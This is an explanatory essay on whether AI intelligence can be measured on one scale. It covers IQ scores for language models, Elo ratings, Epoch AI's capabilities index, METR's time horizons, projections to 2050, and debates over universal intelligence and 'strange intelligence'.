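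In March 2024 ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 right answers, for an IQ of 85. OpenAI's o1 later got 25, which put it ahead of nine in ten people, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* (2026) reported that two models, xAI's Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Pro, had tied at 145 by April 2026. The test has little room above that. Between ChatGPT-4 and o1, each extra right answer added nearly three points, and at that rate answering every question correctly would give an IQ just under 150. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives GPT-5.2 Pro 147, so it must have answered nearly every question correctly.

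The models' training data may have included the public puzzles or discussions of them, so Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept it offline. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported that in April 2025 o3 scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the offline one. That gap is about what one would expect if o3 had partly memorised the public test. But offline scores have risen too. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became the first model to pass 130 on the offline set, with 136, and that Anthropic's Claude 5 Fable got 130. Models took about 15 months to do as well on the unpublished questions as o3 had done on the published ones, and memorised answers can't explain that.

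A site called AI IQ calculates its scores differently. Its creator, the engineer Ryan Shea, sorts 12 AI benchmarks into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. He converts each result into an IQ using hand-calibrated difficulty curves, then averages the four areas. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked first in May 2026 with a score of about 136, VentureBeat reported. Critics replied that AI is too uneven for one number to describe, and one pointed out that GPT-5.5 still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Others complained that Shea had not fully disclosed how he made the curves. The second complaint is more serious for comparing AI with people, because an ordinary IQ of 136 means that someone outscored about 99% of a norm group on the same questions, while Shea's 136 depends on his judgement of how hard each benchmark would be for people.

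### Whether the test measures the same thing in a machine

Many IQ tests include repeating a long string of digits, because people who can do it tend to have good working memory. A cheap phone can repeat a million digits and would score far above anyone, but its score wouldn't measure how well it reasons. Vocabulary raises a similar problem. People who know many words have usually learned quickly from what they happened to read and hear, whereas a language model has trained on much of the internet.

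Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. A test has it if people, or machines, with the same underlying ability get the same scores on average, whichever group they belong to. In the usual statistical model, the score on question i is

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the ability, λᵢ is how strongly the question depends on it, τᵢ is a baseline and εᵢ is random noise. If machines have a higher baseline on vocabulary questions than people do, a machine and a person of equal ability will get different scores. The test may still rank one machine against another, but it can't place machines among people. *Position* (2025), a paper whose full title calls for AI-specific tests in place of human ones, makes the practical point that researchers can estimate these numbers separately for people and for language models. If the numbers differ significantly, the test lacks invariance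 in its strong form. Until someone has checked, a model's score is no evidence that it has the human trait.

The best-documented failures come from personality questionnaires, not IQ tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes several. Three models that filled in a standard questionnaire tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-part structure that human answers show, even where they scored well on a common check of internal consistency. In other work, translating a question changed scores by 5 to 20%. We can't assume these results carry over to IQ tests, because puzzles have right answers and a habit of agreeing matters less.

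IQ tests have also produced warning signs. Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models a set of IQ tests from 1996, as Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The best models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones, but every model got zero on counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern. An adult with a verbal IQ of 125 who could not count a single set of shapes would need a medical evaluation. The study included GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which are now several generations old, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they do show that a machine can be strong in one ability and very weak in another, even when the two usually go together in people.

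Newer models show the same problem in another way. In Tracking AI's April 2026 results, GPT 5.4 Pro scored 145 on puzzles shown as pictures and 73 on puzzles given in words, while Claude-4.6 Opus scored 82 on pictures and 130 on words. Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026) also reports one OpenAI model at 130 on the offline set and 73 on the public one, though memorised answers would produce the opposite pattern. Gaps this large suggest that some low scores come from misread puzzles or another fault in the set-up rather than poor reasoning.

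Test conditions still strongly affected a leading model's score in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small game-like worlds whose rules the player has to discover, and human players solve nearly all of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules but 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The higher score is arguably the fairer one to compare with human results, since people remember what they have just tried. But whoever runs the test has to choose the conditions before comparing the model with people, and here that choice changed the score by 37 percentage points.

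Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) note in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model's correct answer can come from sound reasoning, a memorised pattern or coincidence, and that accuracy alone can't show which. Human test-takers guess and memorise too, but psychologists have spent a century checking how far this distorts their scores.

### What the scores can support

IQ still predicts how well people do at school and at work, most strongly in complex fields such as medicine and engineering, as Dolan notes. AI scores carry information too. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš, 2025) found a pronounced rise in results from Tracking AI's two question sets. The leading models also rose on Shea's scale, from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026, although his benchmarks have little in common with Mensa's puzzles. A new model that scores 136 is therefore very probably more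 capable than an old one that scored 85.

This is good evidence for a ranking of models, but weaker evidence that the scores reflect one general ability, because any two measures that improve over time will rise together. It also gives no reason to assume that IQ predicts the same things about models as it does about people. Someone with an IQ of 136 can almost certainly read a clock, and employers can rely on many such abilities in a person without checking them, but they have to check them in a model.

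These scores also don't show that any model is ahead of every living person. If the bell curve holds worldwide, about 67 million people would score 136 or more, and about 11 million would score at least 145. A perfect score on Mensa Norway's test would put a model level with several million people, and a much better model would get the same score. Measuring how far the better model was ahead of people would require questions that no person can answer, and no norm group could then be used to convert the results into an IQ.

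## Ratings that continue above the human range

An IQ can't go much above 195, because it compares people with other people. Some ratings have no such limit. Elo ratings compare chess players with their opponents, while the ECI and METR's time horizon measure AI models against tasks. A machine can score higher than every living person on these scales, and its rating can keep rising. Whether it can also be "10,000 times smarter" depends on the kind of scale.

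### What "10,000 times" requires

Temperature can be measured on ordinal, interval and ratio scales. "Cold", "warm" and "hot" give only an order. Degrees Celsius have equal intervals, so the increase from 10 to 20 °C is the same as from 20 to 30 °C. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because zero on this scale is only the point where water freezes. The Kelvin scale is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. Measured from there, 20 °C is 3.5% hotter than 10 °C, and something twice as hot as 10 °C would be at 293 °C.

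Saying that one machine is smarter than another requires only a ranking. Saying that AI is improving faster than before requires a scale with equal intervals, because it compares the sizes of two improvements. Saying that something is "10,000 times smarter" requires a ratio scale, where zero means no intelligence and the unit stays the same size for goldfish, people and machines.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that even a ratio scale doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test has 50% more right answers than someone who gets four, but isn't 50% better at maths. Running is a rare exception. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the clock measures almost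 exactly what we mean by "fast". Usually a score matches the ability we care about less closely. It can still rank people correctly, but it can show how many times better one person is than another only if the match is nearly exact.

### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system that chess federations use. Each player has a rating R, and player A's expected score against player B is

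E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a lead of 100 points raises that to 0.64. With a lead of 800 points the exponent is −2, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In a hundred games the stronger player might win 98 and draw two. After each game, a player who did better than expected gains points and the opponent loses them.

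These ratings can rise above the human range because players only need opponents of roughly their own strength. People can play a weak chess engine, the weak engine can play a better one, and so on, until the last engine in the chain is far stronger than any person. The highest rating any person has had is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The best engines are rated about 3,600 on lists based on games between engines. Engines are clearly stronger, but the 700-point gap is approximate because people and engines now seldom meet in rated games.

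The gap shouldn't be read as a multiple, though, because the formula uses only differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every prediction unchanged but would reduce the engine's lead over Carlsen from 25% to 18%.

The ratings can be converted to a ratio scale by giving each player a "strength" of 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating. Doubling a player's strength then doubles the odds of winning against any opponent, and a strength of zero means always losing. A lead of 800 points makes a player 100 times as strong, and Son's factor of 10,000 corresponds to a lead of 1,600 points. Carlsen at his peak had that lead over an ordinary amateur rated 1,282. He was 10,000 times as strong in this sense, but people don't conclude that he has 10,000 times as much chess ability.

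The odds of winning depend on the game as well as on the players. In a game without draws, a player who wins 60% of single games against an opponent will win a 101-game match about 98% of the time. If each match is rated as a single game, the odds rise from 3:2 to about 49:1 and the ratings gap from 70 points to nearly 680, although neither player has improved.

High-level chess also magnifies differences between players. Lewis points out that a strong player loses only after a clear mistake, and that the best engines never make one. They would therefore never lose to a person, however many games they played, so we could call them infinitely better at not losing. Avoiding mistakes is a large part of chess ability, but not all of it. Engines also draw against one another so reliably that tournament organisers start their games from unbalanced positions to show which engine is stronger.

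Ratings for AI models have the same limitation. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, applies almost the same mathematics to benchmarks. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

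score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end provides little information. The index can continue past human level for the same reason Elo can. Epoch can add a new, harder benchmark to the scale as long as some models have taken both it and the older ones.

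The equation doesn't determine where zero is or how big a point is, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the index. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

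On this scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 34% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Epoch AI had set its two fixed points at 10 and 30, the models would score 54 and 10, and the newer one would appear more than five times as capable.

Unlike Elo ratings, these scores can't be converted into a single multiple of the odds of success, because the multiple depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of picture puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 is 44 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That lead multiplies the odds of success by e^(0.08 × 44), or 34, on WeirdML and by e^(0.21 × 44), or about 10,000, on ARC-AGI. Someone could therefore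 use the same gain, made in under two and a half years, to claim that AI had become either 34 or 10,000 times smarter.

### Where people fall on the index

The ECI covers only AI models, so a score of 174 doesn't show how a model compares with people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, from March 2026, tried to fill the gap by treating groups of people as if they were models. (The "Rosetta Stone" is the paper that introduced the index's method.) The lab collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, sorted the test-takers by expertise and fitted them along with the models. It used the original scale, on which GPT-5 came out at 2.81 in this fit:

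| Group | Capability | When leading models get there |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | No date given; just above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The order looks sensible, but it is based on very little data. Most groups have two to four scores. The top performers have two. The best player scored 90% on a benchmark of working out where photographs were taken, and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist scored 90% on a set of hard competition problems. The skilled generalists' score on the same problems comes from one computer science PhD student, who got 40%.

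The lab also had to remove 8 of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and hard for AI. With those benchmarks included, average people scored above experts, because researchers had mostly given average people common-sense tests and experts difficult exams, and the method counts a benchmark as difficult if AI models do badly on it. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change how the two groups rank, and it can also shift the date at which a model passes either of them.

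At the end of August 2026 the lab addressed this by replacing the single scale with four. Each test-taker now has four abilities, each benchmark gives them different weights, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab named the four after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the leading models are above every human group. On one chemistry benchmark the best model got 81% and PhD-level experts 43%. The lab thinks this reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science, since even models from 2023 beat the human groups.
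- On agentic capabilities, meaning long tasks with many steps, models were just reaching skilled generalists. The lab expected them to pass committees of experts by mid-2027.
- On fluid intelligence, meaning abstract puzzles, models had probably passed average people but not experts. The lab forecast that they would reach domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028.
- On older question-and-answer tests people still lead, but only because nobody has run most of those tests on recent models.

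The puzzle forecast may already be too slow, because GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 came out a few weeks after it. The results also depend heavily on assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and without further assumptions the calculation gave different answers each time the lab ran it. The lab therefore required experts to rate at least as high as generalists on everything, and nudged the calculation towards rating each new model above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average people on puzzles but were about to pass every human group on agentic tasks.

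None of these groups comes close to humanity as a whole. The largest team in the data is about 40 mathematicians and strong students, who together solved 35% of a set of research-level problems in four and a half hours.

### METR's time horizon

METR's scale has a more familiar unit. METR gives software tasks to professionals and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI models and records only whether they succeed. For each model it fits the equation

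log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the time a task takes people and p is the model's chance of success. Each time t doubles, the model's odds of success fall by the same factor. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. The left side is then zero, so log₂ h = α/β. How long the model itself takes doesn't matter.

METR's latest time horizon figure, up to 27 hours for public models, comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and doubles about every 3.6 months.

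Hours have a true zero and a fixed unit, so a time horizon of 20 hours is twice one of 10 hours. But how many hours a task takes depends on who does it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people METR timed are skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience who, much like new employees, have no background knowledge of the project. METR's engineers did tasks from their own codebase about ten times as fast. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours may therefore take someone who knows the code three hours.

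Long tasks are also expensive to time. By January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Few tasks were hard enough to test the best models, so the margins of error were wide. Lee reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

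The growth rate is much more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. At the current pace, an error of that size would move any projected date by only about four months.

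Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI does much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI and Google, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 and 9 minutes, respectively. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at the same success rate, are 33 to 41 times as long. The tenfold advantage of people who know the code explains part of this gap. Staff also choose what to delegate, and may hand over harder and messier work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. Even so, a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model will finish half of whatever 27-hour jobs a company gives it.

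### What the trends give for 2050

Both trends are easy to extend to 2050, and doing so shows how much the numbers depend on the tests behind them. The table starts from November 2026 and assumes 14 ECI points a year, a doubling of the time horizon every 3.6 months, a working year of 2,000 hours and 8.2 billion people:

| November | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 174 | 27 hours |
| 2030 | 230 | 139 working years of one person |
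| 2040 | 370 | 184 working years of all humanity |
| 2050 | 510 | 2 trillion working years of all humanity |

The time horizon passes 16 trillion hours, one working year for all of humanity, in August 2038, and the age of the universe about ten months later. At METR's original estimate of one doubling every seven months, it would pass 16 trillion hours in 2049.

The scale measures how long a task takes one person, and no one could spend 16 trillion hours on a task, so we can't take 2038 as the year in which AI matches everyone combined (Reading C). Eight billion people working for a year aren't equivalent to one person working for that long, because some tasks, like building an airliner, need many people however long one person has, and others can't be divided up. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If that physicist would never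 have discovered it, the task has no length for them, and we can't use a time horizon to tell whether a model could do it.

There is also no reason to expect the pattern to hold for much longer tasks. METR had assumed that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated this relationship from METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's assumption was roughly right over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and beyond that the relationship could change again, with difficulty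 rising more slowly or more quickly.

An ECI of 510 is just as hard to interpret. On WeirdML, a model at 300 would fall short of a perfect score by about four parts in a million, and a model at 510 by two parts in ten trillion. No real test could detect the difference, and Epoch AI caps scores at 99.9% in its calculation. The meaning of the points between 174 and 510 will depend on benchmarks that nobody has written yet. A score of 510 also can't be converted into a multiple of human ability, because people don't have a settled score on the index, and dividing by it would be meaningless even if they did.

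### Whether ability has a good y-axis

Lewis, who wrote his essay as a contractor for the research group Forethought, thinks the ECI and time horizon graphs show the same thing with different labels on the vertical axis. The ECI graph is a fairly straight line, while the time horizon graph curves upwards more and more steeply. People use the straight line to argue that AI is improving steadily and the curve to argue that progress is about to explode.

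The equations support him. Since α = β log₂ h in METR's fit, we can rewrite it as

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

This is the ECI equation with the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. If the ECI rises steadily because capability does, a time horizon that measures the same capability must rise exponentially.

The numbers roughly agree too. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate of 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated an ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons on a logarithmic scale with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match.

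The two forecasts for 2050 are therefore nearly the same, even though the ECI forecast puts the best model at slightly less than three times today's score and the METR forecast multiplies its time horizon by 10^24. People can make the forecast progress look reassuring or alarming by choosing which figure to quote.

Lewis argues that neither axis is right. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes, would be more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5, at 293. One version update would then have added more capability than all earlier AI development. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability will always look exponential when measured in human hours. A child might need weeks with a textbook to solve a problem that takes a mathematics student an hour, but few would call the student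 hundreds of times better at mathematics.

He objects that the ECI's equal steps come from its S-shaped curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. On that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. If a straight line connected scores to capability, the first gain would be about 1.5 times as large as the second. Both versions explain between 86 and 87% of the variation in scores, so the data don't show which steps are equal, just as the order of people's scores doesn't show that intelligence follows a bell curve.

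Benchmarks cause another problem, because researchers design them to separate the models of the day. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. Researchers also began to publish many more reasoning benchmarks then, and Lewis finds that benchmarks released since separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Part of the acceleration could come from the new tests if they suited the new models unusually well. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

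Many people who quote Epoch AI's index claim more for it than Epoch AI does. According to Epoch AI, scores mean nothing by themselves and only comparisons between models are meaningful. The scale is "linear" in the sense that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A change in the trend's slope therefore shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. But other things that people care about need not rise in step with the index, and Epoch AI gives the time horizon as an example of one that doesn't.

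Neither side thinks that an ECI of 300 would mean twice the capability of 150. They disagree about what the gaps between scores mean. Lewis's argument on this point is strong, but it doesn't make the index useless. He accepts that the choice of curve hardly changes the broad shape of the trend. Over a few years, with many models taking the same benchmarks, a large change in slope probably reflects a real change in the pace of progress. But the further apart two models score, the fewer benchmarks they have in common, and the more the comparison depends on the choice of curve.

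One claim about the pace of progress already depends on these intervals. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The article describes this as two years of progress in one, which is true only if each point represents the same amount of progress. METR had other evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so it is more certain that progress sped up than that it sped up by a factor of 1.9.

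Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure, because it has a true zero and people already care about it. Measuring in money doesn't make long forecasts more reliable, though. A commenter on his essay pointed out that, on current trends, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Temperature was once in a similar position. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so early thermometers disagreed about which steps were equal, and none had a true zero. Physicists solved both problems by developing a theory of heat, which led to the Kelvin scale. Intelligence has no accepted equivalent, although Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one, universal intelligence, in 2007.

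## Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Legg and Hutter's proposal is the most serious attempt to place every possible mind on a single scale. Reading A doesn't need such a scale, because operations per second can be added up whatever the chips are computing. But anyone who calls a machine smarter than a person or humanity, and means more than that it did better at particular tasks, assumes that intelligence is a single quantity.

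### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that makes observations and chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions, such as a game, a maze or a job. After each action the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. To test an agent at chess, one builds an environment that rewards winning.

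The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, where the total reward can't exceed 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine". The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. Σ sums over every environment that has this reward limit and that a computer could simulate.

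There are infinitely many possible environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests also reward this preference. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58.

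A world with only three environments shows how the sum works. The two agents are a general learner and a chess engine. All the numbers are invented, and a real program for chess would take far more than ten bits:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess engine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pressing the same button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
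| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/8 + 0.1/1,024, or 0.325. The chess engine scores 0.038, because its perfect chess adds only a thousandth of a point.

Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program gets some reward in almost every environment. A program that remembers two steps back ranks higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. The measure therefore ranks simple agents in the order most people would expect.

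### AIXI and the top of the scale

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined in earlier work. It begins by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it lowers the probability of the environments that predicted something else. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, takes the first step of the best one, and repeats the process. No real computer could carry out these calculations. Genewein and colleagues point out that other agents can earn more than AIXI in some environments, but none has a higher weighted average.

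No agent can score higher than AIXI, and AIXI's score may not be far above ours. In the three-environment world, an agent that collected every available reward would score 0.376, only 16% more than the learner. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that in the full measure every agent scores more than 0 and less than 1, because some environments always give full reward and others never give any. They call it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores exactly one half. With those weights, no agent, including AIXI, could score twice as much as a random one. A machine could then score a billion times as much as people only if people did far worse than chance.

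Someone could instead count only the points above the random agent's score. For AIXI to lead by a factor of a billion, people would then have to earn less than a billionth as many of these points. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would score, and they suspect that the human brain is too specialised to do very well in complex environments. But they expect people to master extremely simple ones, which have the largest weights, so a gap that large is hard to believe.

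Other measures have no ceiling. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give by the length of its full description. A table of the 100 single-digit products takes about 700 bits and scores 0.01. The score of a short program that can multiply numbers of any length rises without limit as the numbers get longer. One system can therefore be "a billion times as intelligent" as another on this scale, but a multiplication program can achieve this. Choi says the score always refers to a particular domain, such as arithmetic or chess, so it doesn't rank whole minds on a single scale either.

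### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although no finite number of checks could confirm that a sequence has none. Their reply seems right, since a measure can be useful even if we can only estimate it. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

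The reference machine is a more serious problem. Suppose someone chooses a computer with chess built in, so that chess takes one bit to describe and the two button games take 10 and 11. The chess engine now scores 0.50 and the learner 0.05, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of computer makes little difference, because any such computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching computers changes complexities by at most the translator's length. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity, so a translator of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, could change a weight by a factor of up to 2^1000, or about 10^301.

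Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. They describe a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment in which any departure from one chosen way of behaving ends all reward forever. If the chosen behaviour is to do nothing, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score, while an AIXI built for a different reference machine can get almost the lowest. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter co-invented, is "entirely subjective".

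Such machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter would like to rule them out as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A definition could require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would still have to decide which machine is standard. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, though it supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments.

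The most recent defence is in a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, which Legg and Hutter both worked on. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum extending far beyond people, rather than using it literally. For anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest, or choosing a reference machine that favours those tasks. They accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

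These replies make the measure more relevant to us but less universal. Someone would have to decide which tasks interest people and how much each one counts, which the formula was supposed to settle. According to the report, a specialised system may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set grows towards all computable tasks, most of which interest no one.

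### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel start from nearly the same definition as Legg and Hutter. For Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. But they deny that anyone can reduce this capacity to one number without making arbitrary choices. Their argument comes down to four premises:

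1. There are very many kinds of goals and environments.
2. A system can be excellent with some of them and hopeless with others.
3. No list of goals and environments, and no set of weights for them, is the correct one.
4. Across different kinds of minds, ability at one thing is a poor guide to ability at another.

If all four are true, different weights will produce different rankings of the same minds, and no ranking will be more correct than the others.

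The first two premises are hard to deny. Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the third with human vision. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, but it isn't clear whether vision should count toward the same total as verbal puzzles, or how much weight it should get. They argue that for any model that produces a precise score, another model that is about as plausible will produce a very different one. Leike and Hutter's results strengthen the third premise, because universal intelligence was the best candidate for a set of weights that didn't depend on human preferences.

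AI matters most to the fourth premise. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one field, and makes mistakes that few people would make. They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems with such uneven profiles "savant systems". Schneider points out that today's chatbots already surpass people in some ways, so a developer who wanted one to match an ordinary person would have to make it worse at some things and better at others. Humanlike AI may therefore come too late to serve as a sign that superintelligence is near.

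Some AI models in 2026 had uneven abilities. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, got low scores on simple puzzle games. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game Breakout, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

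Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't take such failures as proof that AI is unintelligent. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence.

### Correlations among people and among machines

The best evidence against the fourth premise comes from psychology. People who are good at reasoning also tend to be good with words, shapes and patterns, which the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed to a general factor, *g*. When abilities go together like this, the weights matter much less. Suppose that every pair of tests has the same correlation r, and that two examiners each add up the scores from n tests, with no test in common. The correlation between their totals is

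nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose two examiners each give the same people 50 tests, with no questions in common. If the correlation between any two tests is only 0.3, the examiners' totals have a correlation of 0.96, so they rank people in nearly the same order. If the correlation between tests is zero, the totals are unrelated however many tests the examiners use.

A single scale can therefore work well for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who divides human intelligence into several largely separate kinds. This is the weakest part of their case, because the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests are among the best-established findings in psychology. But their case doesn't depend on Gardner, because they also point out that the correlations come from one species and may not hold for anything else.

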